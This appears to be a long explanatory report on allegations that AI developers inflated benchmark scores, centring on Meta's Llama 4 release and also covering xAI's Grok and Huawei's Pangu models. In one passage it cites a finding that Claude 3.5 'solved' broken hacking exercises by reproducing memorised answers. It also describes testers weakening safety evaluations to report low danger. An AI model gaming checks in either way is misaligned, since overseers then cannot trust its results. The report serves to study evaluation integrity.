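# Insider allegations that AI developers tuned models to benchmarks: the evidence, the difficulty of checking, and protections for employees

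## Benchmarks, test sets and the ways a score can be inflated

AI developers advertise their large models with scores on standard tests, and some of their current and former employees have alleged that those scores were obtained dishonestly. They usually claim that managers wanted better scores and the team got them by improper means. The best-known case is Llama 4, a family of models that Meta released in April 2025. The seriousness of such a claim depends on what the team did, since "they trained for the test" can describe ordinary engineering or cheating.

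### How a model earns its score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) adopts a definition from earlier work, which adds that the tasks represent a broader ability or set of abilities. For example, the widely used benchmark MMLU contains 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*). Hardly anyone needs a model to answer those particular questions, but people care about the score because they read it as a sign of how much the model knows in general.

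The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and other material over weeks or months to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour through fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, so a benchmark influences a model long before they publish a score.

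To score a model, an evaluator gives it each question, extracts the answer from its response, and checks the answer against a key. For programming tasks, the evaluator runs the code. The score is usually a percentage.

All of this depends on keeping the training data separate from the test set, which is the questions and answers used to score a model. "Anything goes on the training set," as *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* puts it, while the test set serves only to rank the models. Researchers traditionally split one dataset in two, so the separation was easy to keep. But developers now collect training data from across the web, where most well-known benchmarks can also be found.

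*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to two students who both get 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by using the answer key. AI models present a further difficulty because outsiders usually cannot inspect their training data.

Test questions in the training data can inflate a score considerably. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported tests of four public base models on 20 benchmarks. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, would answer a test question and then write out the next questions in the same test set, with their answers, although none of these were in its input. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, together with the official solutions. When the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong, the model's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6,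 and it dropped from first of the four to last. This correction may overstate the inflation, because the model might have solved some of those problems without having seen them. The result also doesn't show how the questions got into the training data or whether anyone put them there deliberately.

### Six practices, from the least serious to the most

This section orders the practices by how hard each one is to defend rather than by how many points it adds. An accident can inflate a score as much as fraud can.

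Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in training data, whether by intent or accident. It can happen by accident if, for example, a company gathers text from millions of web pages and doesn't notice that one is a student's blog working through 200 questions from a public physics benchmark. This happens often. In *Lecture 12* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert recalls that the team behind the open model Tülu 3 found overlaps with benchmarks in several popular open datasets. Researchers accept that accidental contamination happens, but they expect developers to look for it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a careful check that compared all 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. A developer is being dishonest if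 it finds an overlap and publishes the score without mentioning it, or calls the data clean without having checked.

A developer can also raise a score by training a model on tasks that resemble the test. If a benchmark tests whether models can repair faulty Python programs, for example, the developer might pay programmers to write 20,000 new repair exercises in the same format, without copying any from the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) write in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that this is "not a malpractice". Others pejoratively call it "benchmaxxing". Most people in the field accept it as a way to build a model but disagree about how it affects comparisons between models. It becomes dishonest if the company presents the gain as a general improvement in programming while knowing that it disappears when the format changes.

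Hill-climbing on a public score means repeatedly changing a model and keeping the changes that raise that score. Suppose a team tries forty mixtures of training data and each time keeps whichever does best on the same 500 public questions. Even if no question enters the training data, some mixtures win because they happen to suit those 500 questions, and this luck accumulates over the forty rounds. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated querying of the same test data as a separate route by which information about a test reaches a model. According to Lambert, AI companies routinely hill-climb on about 50 prioritised evaluations and publish some of them at the end. The dispute is over reporting, because he says companies don't disclose which public benchmarks they climbed on. It would be false to describe a score on one of those benchmarks as the result of a fresh test.

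Variant selection takes two forms. In the first, a company might enter twelve versions of a chat model on a public leaderboard under code names and announce only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one provider had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Any manufacturer picks its best version to sell, but critics object when a company doesn't say how many it tried, because readers then can't allow for the luck involved. In the second form, a company might report the mathematics score of one version and the coding score of another under a single product name. This is harder to excuse because no single model earned all the advertised scores.

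Most researchers would start to speak of cheating when a model is trained on rephrased test items, at least if this was deliberate. Suppose a test item is to work out how long a 200-metre train moving at 20 metres per second needs to clear a 400-metre bridge, and the training data contains the same question about a 200-metre convoy and a 400-metre tunnel. Both answers are 30 seconds, and a filter that searches for matching strings of words will probably find nothing. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes more generally that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic copies can all survive the removal of exact duplicates. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased items raised a model with 13 billion parameters to the level of the much larger GPT-4.

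Angulo and colleagues offer a usable rule for distinguishing disguised benchmark items from 20,000 newly written exercises. The rule is whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. If so, the item itself got into the data, even if it was paraphrased, translated or given a new layout. The rule is clear enough for a person who watched the data being made, but someone who sees only the finished file may find it very hard to apply, because both kinds of file contain new-looking questions in a familiar style. A company could even say truthfully that it had removed all exact matches and still leave readers with a false impression.

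Last comes training on the test set itself. A week before release, an engineer adds a benchmark's 1,000 questions and answers to the post-training data. Everyone condemns this; *BAITBENCH* calls it "the cardinal sin of ML evaluation". It is also the one practice on the list that makes little sense without concealment. A company that announced it would have a score that nobody had any reason to read. (Adding the questions after the final evaluation is another matter, provided that the published score belongs to the earlier model.)

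### Why the boundary is in dispute

Developers have a reasonable case for training with benchmarks in mind. People want models that can repair code, and developers can use a code-repair benchmark to identify the skills a model needs. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ask, "Why shouldn't training be informed by knowledge about the downstream test tasks?" Some benchmarks come with an official training portion. Lambert mentions the training portions of MATH and GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems, as high-quality data that a company could rationally use if it does not track its progress on the corresponding benchmark.

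Critics reply that the score then stops measuring the skill, and the best evidence for this comes from the same researchers who refuse to call the practice wrong. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of computing power in pre-training, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks, using roughly 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The gap shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from chance.

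The newer models had become better at taking multiple-choice tests and, for the most part, had probably not just memorised the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no advantage in the usual format, where the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. The advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options. Skill at multiple-choice tests is real, but narrower than what a buyer would infer from the headline score.

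Benchmark overfitting is a gain on a benchmark that does not carry over to new tasks of the same kind. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a recent example, in which small changes to 89 programming tasks cut Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of that drop could come from the altered tasks being harder, so the figure is only suggestive. Angulo and colleagues propose that developers decide before scoring how they will alter the questions (new names, new numbers, an irrelevant clause) and then publish both scores. Readers could then see how much of a score depends on familiarity with the questions, though not whether the developer had behaved properly.

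One partial safeguard is a held-out set, which consists of test questions kept secret from the developer. NIST, the US standards institute, has set up an evaluation programme in which data owners submit material that others cannot access, and NIST undertakes to keep it out of model training. This prevents developers from training on the test questions or paraphrases of them, but not on 20,000 lookalike exercises, and it works only while the questions stay secret. Branford and Kraft cite FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose creation OpenAI funded. OpenAI promised not to train on it, but only verbally, and the funding stayed secret until OpenAI had used the benchmark to advertise its o3 model.

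Much of the dispute would be less heated if companies described what they did. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) calls for this kind of disclosure in its title. A statement such as "we trained on similar tasks and selected the best of nine versions" lets readers discount the score. Without it, they cannot tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or more preparation for the test.

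### What depends on a score

Benchmark scores affect sales. Branford and Kraft describe benchmarks as an important lever for marketing, and Sayed and Schuldt, using medicine as their example, treat leaderboards as one of the two main things to consult when choosing a model. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST expects evaluation reports to inform organisations' decisions about what to buy.

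The evidence that scores affect funding and careers is thinner. AInauten's *The leaderboard you can't game funded by the companies it ranks*, a news digest, says that the Arena ranking shapes funding decisions and product launches, but it gives no figures. In *Edwin Chen on AI Data Quality*, a set of interview notes, the chief executive of Surge AI says that researchers' promotions depend on leaderboard rank. His company sells training data and gains if customers distrust benchmarks. Both claims are plausible, but neither source shows how common these effects are.

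Lambert advises treating a one-point gap between two press releases as noise, and says that when two leading models came out in the same week of February 2026, the tiny differences in their headline scores were no help in choosing between them. A team under pressure to gain one point may be working for a difference that a careful buyer would ignore.

### Capability benchmarks and safety evaluations

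The capability benchmarks discussed so far measure how well a model does things that users want. Safety evaluations test whether a model could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and their results affect release decisions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

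The temptation runs the other way here. A high score sells a coding model, whereas a low score on a weapons test spares the developer the cost of safeguards or a delay. A dishonest tester could get one by making a feeble attempt, with few tries and no tools, and reporting that the model failed. Readers would have trouble noticing: when Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine documents that report evaluations, only 13% stated how much effort had gone into drawing out the model's abilities. (The coders often disagreed with each other, so that percentage is rough.)

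In safety evaluations, contamination can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* cites a finding by the research group Transluce that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 "solved" broken hacking exercises by producing memorised answers. For this reason, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends keeping such tests out of the training data. It suggests that a new test is different enough from an old one if solving it is easier than spotting the connection.

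The law treats safety evaluations and capability scores differently. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into legal requirements. An employee who reports a doctored safety evaluation may therefore be reporting the breach of a specific legal duty. A doctored coding score usually breaches no such duty, so the employee has to rely on general rules against misleading customers or investors. The distinction is not always clear. The EU's AI Act will make accuracy a condition of selling high-risk systems once its postponed rules for them take effect, and the same hacking test can appear as a selling point in a model's product announcement and as a warning in its safety report.

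## The Llama 4 allegation, Meta's denial and the later admissions

### The release

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5, 2025. Both came with open weights, so anyone could download the finished parameters, but Meta did not publish the training data. The company also previewed Behemoth, a much larger model still in training. Meta claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks, and it advertised a rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), that rating put Maverick second, just under Gemini 2.5 Pro.

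Llama 4's development had been difficult. *Llama 4’s Rocky Debut*, by Huang and Palazzolo of The Information, recalled that the outlet had reported snags and a short delay the day before the release. The Verge, citing The Information, wrote that Meta had postponed the launch repeatedly because the model fell short of its expectations. Asked why he had released it on a weekend, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered, "That's when it was ready." The team was probably under pressure to improve the model's scores, and people have argued since about how it responded.

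### The anonymous post

The day after the release, someone posted an accusation on 1Point3Acres, a forum for Chinese speakers in North America, and a copy soon appeared on Reddit. According to the technology site VentureBeat, the poster claimed to be a researcher in GenAI, the Meta organisation responsible for Llama. The poster wrote that the internal model still lagged well behind the best open models after repeated training, and that company leadership had "suggested blending test sets from various benchmarks during the post-training process" to get a "presentable" result by an end-of-April deadline. The poster found this unacceptable, and reported having resigned and asked Meta to omit their name from Llama 4's technical report.

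Blending in test sets would mean training on the test, but the poster wrote only that leaders suggested it. In the English versions of the post, the poster never states that engineers went ahead or that Scout or Maverick was trained this way. Readers naturally inferred both because the poster turned next to the released models' poor results. A researcher could have resigned over a suggestion that the team later rejected. The deadline is also a little puzzling, since Meta released the models more than three weeks before it and the poster didn't explain the connection.

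Two translations of the post circulated, and they differ on points that affect the poster's credibility. FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad* reprints one in which missing the deadline "would lead to dire consequences" and a Meta vice-president "also resigned for similar reasons". Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* has one in which Meta "may stop further investment" and the poster has only heard about the vice-president's resignation. The FastML version also describes the poster as "currently in academia", which is odd for someone on a Meta product team. Neowin's version has "currently also active in academia", which would fit a person with two jobs.

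Nobody at Meta confirmed that the poster worked there. VentureBeat called the post unverified and had no reply to its email to Meta, and FastML acknowledged that the post might be bait. The poster's anonymity doesn't help to decide whether the post was genuine, because a real employee would have had good reason to hide and a prankster would have risked nothing. If the poster did work on post-training, they could have known first-hand what managers proposed.

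The claim about the vice-president is easier to check. It presumably refers to Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's research lab FAIR, a separate group from GenAI. She did resign, and according to FastML she announced it on April 1, four days before the release, and gave May 30 as her last day. VentureBeat reports that her farewell message expressed "nothing but admiration and deep gratitude for each of my managers" and that she promoted Llama 4 on the weekend it came out. The message proves little, since departing executives nearly always write something gracious, but it would be strange to promote a model after resigning over how the company had trained it. The date of her announcement doesn't settle the question, because any blending would also have taken place before the release.

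The claim about her motives therefore has no support and is probably wrong. How much this weakens the rest of the post depends on the translation. If Neowin's translation is closer to the original, the poster was repeating a rumour about another department, and an error there would be little reason to doubt the poster's account of their own.

### Two denials from Meta

On Monday, April 7, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president in charge of GenAI, denied on X that the company had trained on test sets, writing, "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He blamed the mixed results on unstable implementations. Other companies run open models on their own servers, where a wrong setting or a software bug can make a good model answer badly. He said Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, so he expected the public services to need several days of adjustment.

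Al-Dahle was well placed to find out what had happened, but he also had a lot to lose, because he led the organisation whose leadership the poster had accused. He bluntly denied that Meta had trained on test sets, and anyone with the training data could disprove that denial if it were false. But it didn't fully address the accusation, which was that leaders had suggested using test sets. Both men could have been telling the truth if someone made the suggestion and the team turned it down.

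He was presumably denying deliberate training, since no one could easily rule out accidental training. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta pre-trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion (a token is a word or part of one). The data came from public sources, licensed data and Meta's own products. It is hard to keep every copy of a public test question out of that much text.

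Outsiders couldn't check the denial against the data either. Stanford CRFM, a university research centre that grades AI companies on disclosure, gave Meta zero on a question about its largest public data sources. Meta did describe its post-training, the stage when the blending allegedly took place. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a compilation of the public technical details, lists light fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning, then light training on preferred answers. A team could use any of these methods with clean data or with test questions.

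A second denial appeared on the forum itself, under the name of Licheng Yu, a research manager at Meta. DataFunTalk's *Meta AI VP Responds to Llama 4 Controversies* paraphrases the post in English. In that account, Yu wrote that the team had listened to complaints about the model's defects and hoped to do better in the next version. He denied that the team had overfitted to any test sets and challenged the accusation of cheating.

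If Yu did write this, it deserves some weight. DataFunTalk describes him as the leader of text-and-image reinforcement learning for both Scout and Maverick, so he would have worked on the stage the poster described. He also put his name to the reply, which the accuser had not done. But he was defending his own work and would have been open to blame if the accusation were true. His exact denial is also unclear, because "overfitting" can cover much more than putting test questions into the training data. DataFunTalk's summary isn't reliable enough to settle what he meant, since it also says Llama 4 has 20 trillion parameters, when even Behemoth had only about 2 trillion.

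### The version on the leaderboard

Meanwhile, researchers reading Meta's documentation found a different problem without an insider's help. The Maverick that had come second on Chatbot Arena was a different version from the one people could download. Meta described the Arena entry in fine print as an "experimental chat version" that it had "optimized for conversationality". The Verge credits TechCrunch with reporting this first.

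Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher, called the comparison "fake" and "sneaky" because Meta had based its marketing on a model it didn't release. VentureBeat reported that he disliked the Arena version's emojis and "juvenile" character, but found the released model "quite smart" when other companies hosted it. FastML thought the Arena version was too wordy and made things up, and noted that it had explained part of how a language model works in terms of family reunions.

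LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, responded two days after the release in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The organisation said it was publishing more than 2,000 head-to-head results so that people could judge the answers for themselves. It also said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to add the public version to the ranking and update its policies. LMArena had its own reputation to protect, so it had a reason to blame Meta's interpretation of the policy rather than the policy itself. According to The Verge, Meta had not explicitly broken any of the leaderboard's rules.

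Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and described the Arena entry as a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". Meta had disclosed the difference from the start. Al-Dahle's release-day announcement, preserved by the independent researcher Simon Willison, attributed the 1417 rating to "an experimental chat version". Few readers noticed, and Willison told The Verge that he regretted not reading the small print. He called the score "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model that had earned it.

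The released Maverick did far worse once LMArena ranked it. FastML puts it just ahead of GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's small, cheap model. Skila AI, a news site and not an especially strong source, reports that it placed 32nd. A fall from second to about 32nd suggests that the tuning had a large effect on voters. The fall is not evidence that Meta trained on test sets, because Arena voters write their own questions and there is no answer key to learn. Meta had chosen a special version for the Arena and released a different one. Researchers later counted 27 private Meta variants on the Arena before the launch, so this was not the company's only attempt.

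### What outside testers found in April 2025

People who tested the released models on other tasks were often disappointed. VentureBeat reported that Maverick had scored about 16% in a user's run of Aider's polyglot benchmark, a set of 225 coding tasks, well below DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. FastML compared this result to that of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, an older model less than a tenth of Maverick's size. FastML also pointed to an early test in which the Llama 4 models did very badly on long texts, although Meta had advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once.

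Other results were more respectable. On LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions are regularly replaced, Maverick scored about 54, just behind Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Meta had claimed Maverick beat. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own evaluations, confirmed Meta's scores on the benchmarks Meta had chosen. FastML notes that Scout at first did no better than GPT-4o mini on Artificial Analysis's combined index, but that the Llama 4 models' scores improved after the company adjusted the format of its prompts.

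That improvement gives Al-Dahle's explanation some support, because the scores rose when the testers changed how they asked the questions, without any change to the model. Bad settings may also have lowered other early results, possibly including the one on Aider.

The confirmation makes it unlikely that Meta invented those numbers, but it doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that had memorised the answers would score just as well when someone else asked the same questions. Contamination would be expected to produce good results on the company's chosen benchmarks and weak ones elsewhere. Running thirty benchmarks and advertising the ten most flattering, which is common enough, would produce the same pattern, so these scores can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

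### Zuckerberg's remark

Zuckerberg discussed the Arena version a few weeks later on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He argued, in the passage that Willison quoted on May 1, that many benchmarks are "quite easily gameable" and reflect uses that ordinary people don't have. For example, he said, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was "a great model" but nowhere near the top of the Arena. He said his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top, and that the released model ranked lower because it had "no tuning for that at all".

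Zuckerberg's account goes further than the April statement from Gabriel, the spokesperson, who described a chat model that also happened to do well on the leaderboard. Zuckerberg described tuning a model that could reach the top, and he offered this as proof that the leaderboard was easy to game. He was defending his company and had good reason to make the ranking sound unimportant. But he had no obvious motive to overstate how deliberate the tuning was, so his account is fairly credible on that point.

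He was talking only about the Arena, not MMLU, coding tests or any other benchmark with fixed answers. He didn't concede that Meta had misled anyone or explain why it had put the Arena rating in its launch announcement if it thought little of the Arena.

### LeCun's admission

The strongest statement from a named insider came in January 2026, when the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. He said of Llama 4 that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* paraphrases the second remark, while Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* puts it in quotation marks.

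LeCun did not lead the team he was describing. He had stepped down as director of Meta's research lab in 2018, and The Decoder notes that he had recently claimed almost no involvement in the company's language models since the first Llama. He probably learned about the benchmarks from colleagues. As chief scientist he was well placed to hear about them, and his account fits what Meta had already disclosed about the Arena, but he did not choose the versions or run the tests himself.

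He was also leaving after a series of disagreements. He regards large language models as a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, and complained that Meta's new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled". The company had put him under Alexandr Wang, a much younger executive whom he called inexperienced. His own start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is developing an alternative to language models, so a story about a language-model team in trouble could help him. But he also had reason to stay on good terms with Meta. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, he had announced in November that Meta would be a partner of the new company. He might therefore have preferred to say nothing, which makes the admission somewhat more believable.

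LeCun's statement is also vague. In the remarks that these outlets report, he didn't name the benchmarks, say how many versions there were or identify who made the decision. He may have meant only the Arena, in which case he was describing more frankly something already public. If he meant that Meta used one version for the mathematics score and another for the coding score, that would be new and considerably worse. His plural, "different models for different benchmarks", suggests this second reading. But Artificial Analysis confirmed Meta's scores on the benchmarks it checked, which is some evidence against it. LeCun might have been referring to other benchmarks, or speaking loosely.

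Al-Dahle's denial that Meta had trained on test sets is consistent with LeCun's admission of variant selection, which a team can do without putting test questions into its training data. The accusation on 1Point3Acres therefore remains unconfirmed, although LeCun's remark doesn't refute it.

The admission probably shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether the original accusation is true by much. It makes the accusation somewhat more likely, because a team willing to fudge results in one way may be willing to do it in another. But a team that can improve its numbers by choosing among versions also has less need to do something that would end careers if it came out.

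### What changed inside Meta

LeCun told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this". He said Zuckerberg then "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization", a remark that Small (2026) also reported in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*. According to LeCun, many people had already left and more would follow.

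The reorganisation is well documented. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Wang, as its first chief AI officer. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Wang then took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and recruited researchers from rivals with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. In the autumn Meta began cutting roughly 600 AI jobs. In November LeCun was telling colleagues he planned to leave, according to a Financial Times report cited by Smith (2025).

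In March 2026, Meta set up another AI engineering group under Maher Saba, an executive from its virtual-reality division. The group reports to the chief technology officer and works alongside Wang's unit. In April, Wang's unit released its first model, Muse Spark. Unlike Llama 4, it did not come with open weights.

It is less clear that the benchmarks caused all this. Llama 4 was a commercial disappointment, and Zuckerberg might have replaced the team over a weak model even if its scores had been honest. LeCun's words are ambiguous, because "involved in this" could refer to the fudging or to the whole release. Slashdot summarized it as "the release". Zuckerberg's relaxed tone on the podcast is also some evidence against the idea that the Arena version in particular had infuriated him, though chief executives don't usually show anger at staff in interviews.

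Distrust of Meta's scores continued after the team was gone. Kahn reported Muse Spark's results with the condition that they hold up when independent experts test the model. The newsletter Understanding AI suspected that the scores overstated how useful the model was in practice and criticised Meta's "metrics-obsessed culture".

### How the accusation hardened

People retelling the story have steadily claimed more than the evidence supports. It first changed within days. The anonymous poster had written that leaders suggested blending in test sets, but ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* described a rumour that Meta had trained Maverick and Scout on them. Neowin's summary was similar, though its translation of the post, printed below the summary, still said "suggested". Al-Dahle was also answering this stronger version. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating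 Llama 4 Benchmark* relayed a jibe from a former Meta researcher, who linked the new allegations to an earlier study that had found test questions in Llama 1's training data. Beebom took her to mean that manipulation was a company strategy.

Other outlets called the Arena affair "cheating". Gizmodo's *Meta Cheated on AI Benchmarks* and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* are both about the experimental chat version. Whether using it was cheating is a matter of opinion, since Meta had mentioned the version and broken no explicit rule. But the headlines appeared in the same week as the rumour about test sets, and a reader who saw only the headlines could easily think they confirmed it.

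After LeCun's interview, Slashdot's headline included the words "Departing Meta AI Chief Confirms Llama 4 Benchmark Manipulation", which is a reasonable description if "manipulation" means using different versions of the model. Skila AI was wrong to write that he had "confirmed the worst". The worst accusation was training on test sets, and none of the remarks that either outlet quotes address it.

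By April 2026, the admission was being attributed to Meta itself. Kahn wrote in Fortune that the company "later admitted" using specialised, unreleased versions, each tuned for particular tasks, to raise its scores in those areas. Meta's own statements acknowledged only one tuned version, for the Arena, which Al-Dahle had mentioned on the day of the release. The claim about several versions for several benchmarks comes from LeCun, who was leaving Meta and speaking for himself.

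*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation*, a paper by Liang, Yu and colleagues for the 2026 conference of the AI research association AAAI, also repeats the accusation. It says that Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5 "have been reported" to have undergone training contaminated with test data. Its source for Qwen 2.5 is a research paper on contamination, while its source for Llama 4 is a news story from the website Tech Startups, whose headline refers to "cheating allegations". The word "reported" is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish a study from a rumour, and later researchers who cite the paper may not check its sources.

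Liang and colleagues had a method that might have produced evidence of their own. They compared a model's scores on public benchmarks with its scores on new questions generated from recent scientific articles, where a large gap suggests the public scores are inflated. They published this comparison for about 15 models, including several earlier Llamas, but not for Llama 4.

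## Other insider accounts and leaked documents

The anonymous Llama 4 post gave outsiders very little to check, but three other disclosures from 2025 gave them more. Business Insider described instructions to contractors working on xAI's model Grok, an anonymous letter accused a team at Huawei of repackaging other companies' models, and a contractor complained that OpenAI had secretly paid for a benchmark it later used in its advertising. None of these sources alleged that a company had trained on a test set, so they have little bearing on whether the accusation against Meta is true, but they help show what makes an insider's account believable.

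### xAI and WebDev Arena

In July 2025 Business Insider reported on documents for contractors on Outlier, a platform where Scale AI hires people to produce training data. The documents instructed them to raise Grok's rank on the WebDev Arena leaderboard and to beat one of Anthropic's Claude models. According to *Grok 3 Overtakes Coding Leaderboards Amid Benchmark Scrutiny*, a brief account from AI CERTs, a company that sells professional certifications, Outlier allegedly supplied prompts that resembled the leaderboard's tasks.

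LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, also runs WebDev Arena, where a user asks for a web application, two models each build one, and people vote for the better result (Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, *WebDev Arena*). Neither arena has an answer key to learn, so the contractors could only write requests of the same kind. The documents therefore describe training on tasks that resemble the test, which is a widely accepted practice.

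AI CERTs reports that LMArena's chief executive defended the project by calling data collection through contractors a normal part of model development. He was probably right that it is common, given Lambert's account of routine hill-climbing. But LMArena benefits when companies care enough about its rankings to pay for this kind of work.

Critics replied that such hill-climbing can overfit a model to a public test. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, argued that incentives may distort real progress when leaderboard prestige drives what companies build. She had helped write a critical study of Chatbot Arena, and her employer competed with xAI, so she wasn't neutral either.

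Both sides could be right, because a normal practice can still make a ranking less informative. Suppose voters prefer web pages with smooth animations. Contractors could teach a model to add animations to everything, and it would win more votes even if its code were no easier to maintain. A company choosing a coding model by rank could then pick it over one that writes more maintainable code.

The instructions are good evidence of what the project was for. They don't show how much the contractors' work changed Grok or how many places it gained in the ranking. They also don't show that xAI misled anyone, which would depend on how the company described the ranking to customers.

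### Huawei's Pangu models

The Huawei dispute is about where a model came from, not whether its benchmark scores were legitimate. It is relevant because the accuser described similar pressure for results and because outsiders had something they could measure.

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model with open weights. It is a "mixture of experts", a model made up of many smaller networks, only some of which run for any given word. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the company wanted to show that models trained on its own Ascend chips could compete with the world's best, at a time when US export controls limited China's access to Nvidia chips.

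On July 4 a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had not trained the model from scratch. They thought it had converted Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B into a larger mixture of experts and continued training it, a procedure known as upcycling.

#### The 0.927 correlation

The researchers compared two models' attention matrices, which are large tables of numbers that help a model relate words to one another. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains four of these matrices. For each matrix, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of its numbers, which measures how widely they are spread. Plotting this value layer by layer gives a curve for each of the four kinds of matrix. The researchers then rescaled the curves so that only their shapes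 mattered, stretched the shorter curve if one model had fewer layers, and calculated the correlation between the two models' curves. A correlation of 1 means the curves have the same shape, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

For Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models that Yoon and colleagues compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also looked at models with known ancestors, including a mixture of experts that Alibaba had openly made by upcycling a smaller Qwen model. Its curves still resembled the smaller model's.

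According to *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025), some commenters objected that standard deviations are not enough to establish that one model derives from another. The analysis gives this objection some support, because correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and the correlation of 0.927 is only slightly higher. Twelve models also make only 66 pairs, a small sample for judging which correlations are extraordinary.

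The paper is also inconsistent, putting Pangu's training at 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. It asserts that the model's core contributors "are probably aware of their misconduct", which no correlation could show. Its authorship is unclear, because it lists six names while zhangxinyue describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. That uncertainty matters less than doubt about a witness's identity would, because both models' weights were public and anyone with the skill could repeat the calculation.

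Later research suggests that HonestAGI's method is better than its critics thought. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compared several such methods on a benchmark of models whose relationships are known. HonestAGI's method was right 99.6% of the time. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, it caught 99.2% of the related ones.

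The same researchers trained small models from different random starting points and found that models trained on the same data may develop similar attention features, even when their weights are otherwise unrelated. This is a possible innocent explanation, since Huawei and Alibaba could well have used overlapping data. But the experiment doesn't show that overlap alone could produce a correlation as high as 0.927, and the benchmark results suggest that it rarely does. Zhang and Goldstein listed Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin".

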